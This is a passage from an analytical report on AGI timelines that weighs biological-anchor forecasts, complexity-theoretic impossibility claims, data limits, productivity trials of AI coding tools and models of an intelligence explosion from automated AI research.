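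Ord argues that some recent gains came from letting agents use more computation on each task, so the cost of the hardest tasks agents can do may be rising, perhaps towards what a person would charge. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Both can be true. For example, if an agent's first successful week-long project costs $10,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, the same project will cost $1,000 a year later, while the newest agents attempt longer and more expensive ones. The 50% horizon measures what agents can do regardless of cost, so they may not compete with human workers on price until a year or two after they can first do the work.

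## Theoretical arguments about whether current methods can reach AGI

The time horizon shows how fast AI agents are improving, but not whether the methods behind the improvement can reach AGI. In principle, theory could answer that in advance. Before anyone built an atomic bomb, physicists used the idea of critical mass to work out what one would need, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem has no practical solution.

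In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system capable enough to transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. Other researchers expect current methods to keep improving but to fall short of AGI.

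### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report for her employer, Open Philanthropy, which was already funding work on AI risk and wanted to know how urgent it was. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, enough to double the world economy in less than four years. AGI could arrive without causing such growth, so her dates are not strictly for AGI.

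Cotra started from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was probably enough to match the brain. Cotra allowed for less efficient software and assumed that running a transformative model would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience. The compute needed to train it is much less certain, so she spread her probability over six "anchors", each a different way of estimating it from biology.

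| Anchor | What determines the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
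| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

As Epoch AI explains, she held back the remaining 10% in case every anchor was much too low.

A horizon here is the amount of experience the model needs before it can learn whether it did well, so it differs from METR's time horizon. Guessing the next word gives feedback almost at once, while running a project may take days. For these anchors,

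training computation = FLOP per second × horizon in seconds × number of training samples.

The logarithmic midpoint of the medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours. A network of this size might need roughly 10¹⁴ samples, since larger networks need more data. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 3 × 10⁴ and 10¹⁴ gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 100 billion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford such a run. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to about 1% of US output. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. With a three-year halving time, the medium-horizon row works out as follows:

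| | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Spending on the largest run | $180 billion | $500 billion |
| Affordable computation (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
| Required computation (FLOP) | 3 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2040 the largest run would still be about 64 times too small. It would reach the required size in about 2046 and be seven times larger than necessary in 2050. Cotra did this calculation with probability distributions instead of single values and combined the results using her weights. AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile* gives her original median as about 2052 and her revised median, from 2022, as about 2040. She moved it partly because she had come to think that a model good at automating AI research might be transformative even if it couldn't do everything else.

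### How well the anchors have held up

Some of her inputs were very accurate. Her assumptions about spending and hardware imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers at Epoch AI estimate that Grok 4, one of that year's largest models, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate applied to the medium-horizon row from 2020 onwards and nothing else changed, the affordable and required amounts of computation would meet in about 2033 instead of 2046. But algorithms would then have to cut the requirement about 700,000-fold in 13 years. Cotra had capped the total improvement because she doubted that such gains could continue indefinitely.

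The compute requirement is much harder to check than the inputs. In its simplest form, the lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much and did not produce AGI, which counts against this simple form, though Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight and adjusted it upwards. No one can test the larger estimates until a developer trains a model on that scale or builds AGI with less.

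Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that one tells us little about how much the other needs. He cited earlier forecasts of the same kind, including one from 1988 in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Computers became that fast, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also thought a new method might need far less computation, so he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. His objection is a good reason to distrust her median, but it doesn't support an early date any more than a late one, since Moravec expected human-level AI too soon.

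Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report on his blog, Cold Takes. *Forecasting Transformative AI* calls the report's method the best available for making a best guess, but concedes that it has much less history behind it than climate modelling. In a follow-up, he argued that the method is better at bounding the date of transformative AI than pinpointing it. Evolution produced human intelligence through an enormously wasteful search, which the report estimated took about 10⁴¹ FLOP. He reasoned that if developers can afford a comparable amount of computation before 2100, transformative AI is likely this century even if they need far more computation than they now expect.

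Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report in 2022, questioned whether it supports such conclusions, because being able to afford the computation doesn't mean knowing how to use it. Evolution is also less of an upper limit than it appears, because the 10⁴¹ figure covers the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. A developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate enough of that environment to make intelligence useful. Even if Karnofsky's bound is correct, it applies to the whole century, while most funders have to decide about the next ten years.

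Scott Alexander, a blogger who followed the debate, notes that Cotra's model is explicit but that people chose how to build and use it by intuition (quoted in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Ajeya Cotra*). His point applies to both sides. The clearest example is the weights on the horizons. Moving Cotra's 30% from the medium horizon to the long one would give a later date, and no experiment yet shows which choice is right.

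### The claimed proof that AGI is intractable

Van Rooij and her colleagues, who mostly work in cognitive science and computer science, accept that the mind may be a kind of computation but argue that nobody can recreate it by learning from data, because the resources needed would grow too fast. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

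They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They call her task AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, such that

P(A(s) is a human-like behaviour) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

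B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, so the program Dr Ingenia is looking for only has to do slightly better than 1%. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

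The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of inputs x paired with outputs y, each 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given a standard but unproven assumption about hard problems. The argument then goes as follows:

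1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Run the learning method on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, almost certainly none does.
5. The learning method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

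Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that can look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that dividing the mind into parts and learning each separately can't help, because anyone who could do that and recombine the parts would have solved the intractable problem.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point is the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D changes meaning during the argument. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but to solve every Perfect-vs-Chance problem, the learning method has to work on any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones unlike any human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those.

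He shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "AGI" with "classifying the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these images is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs have regularities that suit certain kinds of neural network. Repairing the proof would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn despite that structure. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working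 memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include the written steps, learning becomes easier.

Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether AGI is possible, and he seems clearly right. The theorem establishes that no method can learn everything. Computer scientists already knew this, and it would be true whether AGI was five years away or could never be built, so the theorem's likelihood ratio is about 1, meaning it provides almost no evidence either way.

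Even if the proof were repaired, a funder might learn little from it about the next ten years. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, not the point at which it becomes impractical. Computer scientists often solve useful cases of generally intractable problems. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that advances in AI and computing have already brought most of the practical benefits people expected if such problems turned out to be easy, while encryption remains unbroken.

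The journal that published the claimed proof accepted Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That year, van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI. In the article's main text, they treat the theorem as established and don't answer the objection about D.

Their original paper also makes the claim hard to test. They write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Careful tests have exposed many false claims of human-like ability, but if every good result counts as a sign of poor testing, no result could show that the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour. Their argument against the idea that AGI is inevitable is stronger. We can only know that a search will succeed in practice if we have a method that will find the answer in a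 reasonable time, and nobody has shown that current methods will.

Guerzhoy makes a broader argument against intractability in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either an exponentially unlikely accident happened on Earth or the standard assumption about hard problems is false. This is a good reason to think intelligence is not altogether out of reach. But evolution had a planet and hundreds of millions of years, so its success doesn't show that a company has the resources to repeat it.

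### Whether language models can learn how the world works

Many skeptics think current methods will produce better systems but not AGI, without claiming that AGI is impossible. In a 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76% of respondents held a similar view, considering it unlikely that scaling would be enough. Guerzhoy sorted well-known skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply and found that a surprising number concern learnability. According to these arguments, a large enough network could represent the missing ability, but nobody could train it to do so with a feasible amount of data.

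Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of this middle position. He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of different actions so that the system can compare them and plan. In a 2022 paper he proposed training such models largely on video, and having them predict the important features of what comes next instead of every pixel. Predicting every leaf on a tree, for example, would waste most of the system's computation, since it may only need to predict that the tree will still be there.

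He thinks text contains too little of this information. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Children therefore have a rich source of information besides language. However, much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people born blind develop general intelligence without it.

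LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. Today's agents can revise their work. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence that they can do this over very long stretches of work, at least when a computer identifies the errors.

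Supporters of scaling reply that a model may build a world model if it needs one to make good predictions. Guerzhoy notes that LeCun's argument doesn't rule out a large network representing one, so whether it can learn one is an empirical question. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the scaling side, because the program that GPT-6 Astra wrote to predict the guards' patrols is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very simple world. Developers now also train models on images and in simulated environments, so a success for these systems wouldn't refute LeCun's claim that text is insufficient.

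Physical work would be a better test. A language model could control a robot in kitchens it has never seen, while a system built to LeCun's design controls an identical robot. If the language model needs thousands of hours of practice in each kitchen and the other system needs only a few, LeCun is probably right about what language models lack. If both need only a few hours, a separate kind of world model is unnecessary for this work.

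### The finite stock of human text

Even if language models can learn everything they need, they may run out of text to learn from. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The stock of text implies a limit on training computation. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is roughly 50 times as much as Grok 4 used, but well below the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that chips and electricity might allow by 2030. Experiments suggest that a model can be trained on the same text about four times with little loss in performance. Since the optimal computation grows with the square of the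 amount of text, four passes would raise the limit sixteenfold, to about 4.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop scaling before 2030, though it could become a serious constraint soon afterwards.

Developers can also generate data. A model can try a mathematics problem a thousand times, and a checker can pick out the correct solutions for the model to learn from. Without a filter like this, a model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse. The method has worked well for mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to apply to advice or management, where nobody can easily check thousands of attempts.

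Some work leaves little public text for models to learn from, since therapists seldom publish recordings of their sessions and companies negotiate in private. Proponents of scaling expect models to get better at such work anyway, because skills learned from plentiful data will carry over. Skeptics expect these fields to lag further behind those with plentiful data. A funder could test this by trying successive models on private negotiations or therapy training exercises that no developer has seen. If scores rise nearly as fast as they do in programming, scarce data is a smaller obstacle than it seems.

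### Whether AI could invent what it lacks

If current methods are missing something, AI systems might help researchers find it. Skeptics call this argument circular. Research requires responding to surprises and having new ideas, and they believe current systems can't do either, so they don't expect those systems to discover how.

The objection is logically too strong, because a system that forgets everything between sessions could still design a network that remembers, just as people who couldn't fly invented the aeroplane. The system would need research ability, and the machine-checked mathematics from 2026 is evidence that models can have new ideas in at least one field. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble deciding which ideas were worth pursuing. That weakness matters more here than a lack of memory, because developers can give an agent notes much more easily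 than good judgement.

The possibility that AI will help find new methods affects skeptics' estimates more than believers'. In the earlier example, the planner and the skeptic both gave AGI within ten years a 10% chance if known methods don't suffice. If AI-assisted research raised that chance to 25%, the planner's overall estimate would rise from 26% to 35%, while the skeptic's would nearly double, from 14% to 27.5%. Evidence that AI is getting better at finding new ideas therefore matters more to someone who thinks AGI requires one.

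It would be convincing if an AI system proposed a training method and outside teams then found that it solved a problem such as learning from very few examples. Faster code for existing methods would be much weaker evidence, because both sides expect AI to produce it.

### How much a funder can take from theory

Neither side has an accepted quantity comparable to critical mass. Frisch and Peierls's conclusion held even though their estimate of critical mass was off by a factor of about 80, but Cotra's anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Developers have already passed the bottom of that range and may not reach the top this century, so the answer depends largely on the choice of anchor.

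The theoretical arguments are too uncertain to justify public spending on one technical route, but they may still justify preparation. Cotra's original forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, about eleven years after she wrote. A funder who looked only at her median, which was more than 30 years away, would have missed that this 10% matches the break-even probability of the example security programme.

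Models like Cotra's can also help identify which measurements matter. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of such models, publish how much the results depend on those assumptions, and compare the predictions with what happens. In the medium-horizon example, one change to the rate of algorithmic progress moved the forecast date by 13 years, so better measurements of that rate would be worth funding.

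Waiting for a proof in either direction would be unwise. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that one is possible.

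## Evidence from real work and from AI research itself

If AGI may arrive before anyone proves it is possible, its early signs should appear in what people and companies produce. Skeptics therefore argue that systems close to matching people at most tasks should already be adding noticeably to output. Programming is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do.

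### Trials with working programmers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

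People who know a project thoroughly have the least to gain from an AI assistant that doesn't know it, so the slowdown may not apply to most programmers. The mistaken belief matters more, because AI companies often measure their progress by asking their own staff how much faster they work with AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 gave them less reason to accept. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided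 tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The missing tasks were therefore the ones where AI helped most, so the true gain is probably larger.

The 19% slowdown that a skeptic might still cite applies to tools from early 2025, but the second trial doesn't establish a large gain. The refusals suggest that developers value AI, though the first trial showed that people can believe a tool is helping when it slows them down.

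A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm over 28 months. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to approve. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

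That raw figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which compares developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same months. Two stricter methods give average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, though both probably understate a gain that grows with use.

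The extra pull requests do not look like padding. Their median size nearly doubled, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of them. But each reviewer handled twice as many. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other firms should expect smaller gains.

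### From written code to software people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The estimates below cover the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

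| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Even counting releases overstates the benefit to users. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching increase in downloads or reviews. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

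Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by "weak links", steps that people still have to do and that limit the whole process. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with two steps and invented equal weights is

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it. Both start at 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If AI also raised H to 2.8, however, output would be 2.8 times as high.

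Output could therefore grow modestly for years while AI took over one step after another, then jump when it took over the last. Today's coding gains don't prove that AI can replace programmers, but we should expect modest growth even shortly before AI can do the whole job.

### Whether small economic effects count against AGI

Adoption outside software has been slower. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau has since widened the question to cover any business function, so its newer, higher figures aren't comparable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average,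 the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Skeptics draw a conclusion from figures like these:

1. A system close to AGI could do a large share of paid work.
2. Companies would soon use it for that work, and output per worker would rise sharply.
3. Output per worker has not risen sharply.
4. Today's systems are therefore not close to AGI.

The usual reply to the second step is that general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, tend to raise productivity only after a long delay. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Some economists point out that firms gained from computers only when they also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. Firms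 pay for these changes at once and benefit later, so their measured productivity can fall at first.

The company that He and colleagues studied went through a short version of this. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and roughly doubled only after nine months of use. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. These results suggest that people need time to adapt and that older systems limit the gains.

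But the reply weakens as AI gets closer to AGI. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to benefit from electric motors, but a system that could learn a job as a person does could start right away in the job as it stands. Companies already know how to use new employees. Slow adoption is therefore a good explanation for the limited effect of today's tools, but it would be a poor one if a supposed AGI also had little effect.

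As an invented example, suppose economic statistics had an 80% chance of looking this unremarkable if AGI is coming within ten years, and a 95% chance if it is not. The planner who began at 26% should then lower that estimate only slightly, to about 23%.

The claim that AI's payoff is merely delayed can be tested only if it comes with a time limit. Firms founded around AI offer a test because they have no old workflows to reorganise. Suppose agents can complete month-long projects in tests, but two or three years later new software firms still don't produce more per employee, counting only software that people use. Believers should then stop blaming slow adoption. Skeptics would have to concede part of their case if clients began paying for complete projects done by AI that nobody had repaired before delivery.

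The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing this now. Scale AI, a data company, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built it from projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When it was released in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is much stronger evidence than a coding benchmark, because design, video and architecture projects fail on details that no automatic test would check. But the developer reported the latest score itself, and each project comes with a finished brief, whereas freelancers spend much of their time finding out what the client wants. The index also doesn't measure how much clients pay for AI-completed projects, which would be a better test.

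### Company revenue and investment

Believers sometimes answer that investors have already judged AGI feasible. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more informative signals, since investors lose money if they are wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leading AI companies are investing more, as a share of US output, than was spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

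However, when a company builds data centres because its chief executive expects AGI, the spending shows that the forecast is sincere but little else. Treating the forecast and the spending as separate evidence counts the same belief twice. Rivals then invest to avoid falling behind, and their spending looks like independent agreement even though it is a reaction to the first company's.

Large investments also don't show that investors think AGI is likely. Spending $100 billion for a 5% chance of $2 trillion breaks even on average, so an investor can pay that much while believing the project has a 95% chance of failing. Data centres can also make money from ordinary chatbots and coding tools, so investors may fund them even if they think AGI is decades away. In 2023, interest rates were evidence against AGI arriving soon, according to the prize-winning essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow.

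Revenue is better evidence because customers pay for what a system does now. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at leading AI companies is growing about threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic. Revenue may understate the technology's value, since experiments asking people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots suggest a benefit well above what the companies earn. But some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the AI companies' own budgets still depend mainly on investors' expectations.

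High revenue is also weak evidence of generality, because a company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from programming alone even if its models couldn't learn another job. The spread of revenue across kinds of work would be more informative, especially work whose results a computer can't check. A steady rise in what law firms, hospitals and builders pay after their trial contracts end would be better evidence than a doubling of total revenue.

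### How much AI research AI already does

Most arguments for near-term AGI now depend on AI becoming able to do AI research. If it could, its developers would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt, because they could use each new model to build the next one.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) says that Anthropic's stock-market filing puts the share at over 90% for September. Amodei's forecast of 90% therefore came true at his own company about a year late.

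The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster people work, because someone still has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study period, but their preferred estimate of the productivity gain was only 46%.

Anthropic tracks a more ambitious measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Sarma and colleagues proposed 50% as the trigger, but developers usually hand over the easiest work first, so going from 26% to 50% may be harder than going from 1% to 26%. OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

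These claims warrant caution because both companies measured themselves and some evidence points the other way. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal data found much slower progress on staff's real assignments than on benchmarks.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

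Chan and colleagues make the fullest recent case that automating AI research could lead quickly to superhuman systems. Their group includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Some of them can therefore see unpublished evidence, and some have a financial interest in the subject. The argument runs as follows:

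1. AI already does a large and rapidly growing part of AI research and development.
2. It will probably automate most of this work within a few years, and possibly all of it.
3. A developer could then run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers.
4. These researchers would improve AI software, and the better software would support more or better researchers.
5. The growth in research effort could outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
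6. Limits on chips, data, time and the remaining human tasks might not stop the process.
7. AI progress could therefore speed up so much that years of advances take months or less.

Evidence for the first step is good, though the doubts about self-measurement apply. The second step depends partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend. The paper is more careful about this than Hattiangadi and colleagues suggest. It mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates projects lasting months by mid-2028, and says people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

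The third step converts OpenAI's computing capacity into a number of researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would fill a person's working day, which works out to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it doesn't show that any of these researchers would be expert.

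For steps four and five, they use a standard economic model of innovation in which

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ−β).

A is software quality, λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and c is a constant. After full automation, progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging the inputs gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

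That result is very sensitive to r. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take a little over six years. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, so the data don't rule out such a slowdown. The estimates also come from a period when developers were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case the true r is lower. But the estimates leave out improvements made after an AI model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

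The formula must also fail at some point, because continuing the series of ever-shorter doublings gives infinite software quality after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits rule this out, and that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

### What could stop the process

The sixth step has the weakest support. Chips are probably the most serious constraint, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Suppose a convincing test needs a training run one-hundredth the size of the largest model. If the largest model grows tenfold, so does the computing power needed for every test, and millions of automated researchers would be waiting for the same machines. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest model, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence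 explosion. If researchers can learn enough from very small experiments, such an explosion remains possible. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is right.

Training time is a related problem. A large training run can take three months or more, but in the model a year of progress takes only five weeks. Developers would have to get most of their gains by improving models they had already trained, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

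The need for experimental data would slow some fields more than others. An agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see within hours whether it helped, but a biologist may wait months for a result. Chan and colleagues show, only in theory, that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome bottlenecks from work that remains hard to automate. They say that data on which tasks will stay difficult are missing.

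The argument therefore supports its conclusion that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves preparation, but it gives much weaker support for a particular date. A funder deciding on security work could reasonably use it to raise p, particularly the part of p that falls in the next few years, when slow programmes would help least.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already good enough to keep speeding up its own development. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would accelerate even if the company added no people or chips. Full automation of research does not guarantee it, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

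return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate from past models that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They assume a return to research of 1, which means that research effort has to double to keep progress steady after efficiency doubles. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%, which roughly doubles it over 4.5 points.

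To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Measurements from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about 48%. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

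Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's first trial is a good reason to agree. Technical workers in a later METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling would be only about 4% per point.

However, the 15% threshold depends on the assumed return to research, which is roughly the r that Chan and colleagues use:

| Return to research | Gain needed per point |
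|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 1.4 (average used by Chan and colleagues) | 11% |
| 1.9 (their highest central estimate) | 8% |

The comparison is rough because the two papers define research effort slightly differently, but it shows that a plausible change in one input would put the 9% estimate above the threshold. The correction could also go the other way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency has not sped up to match, the return to research has fallen below 1.

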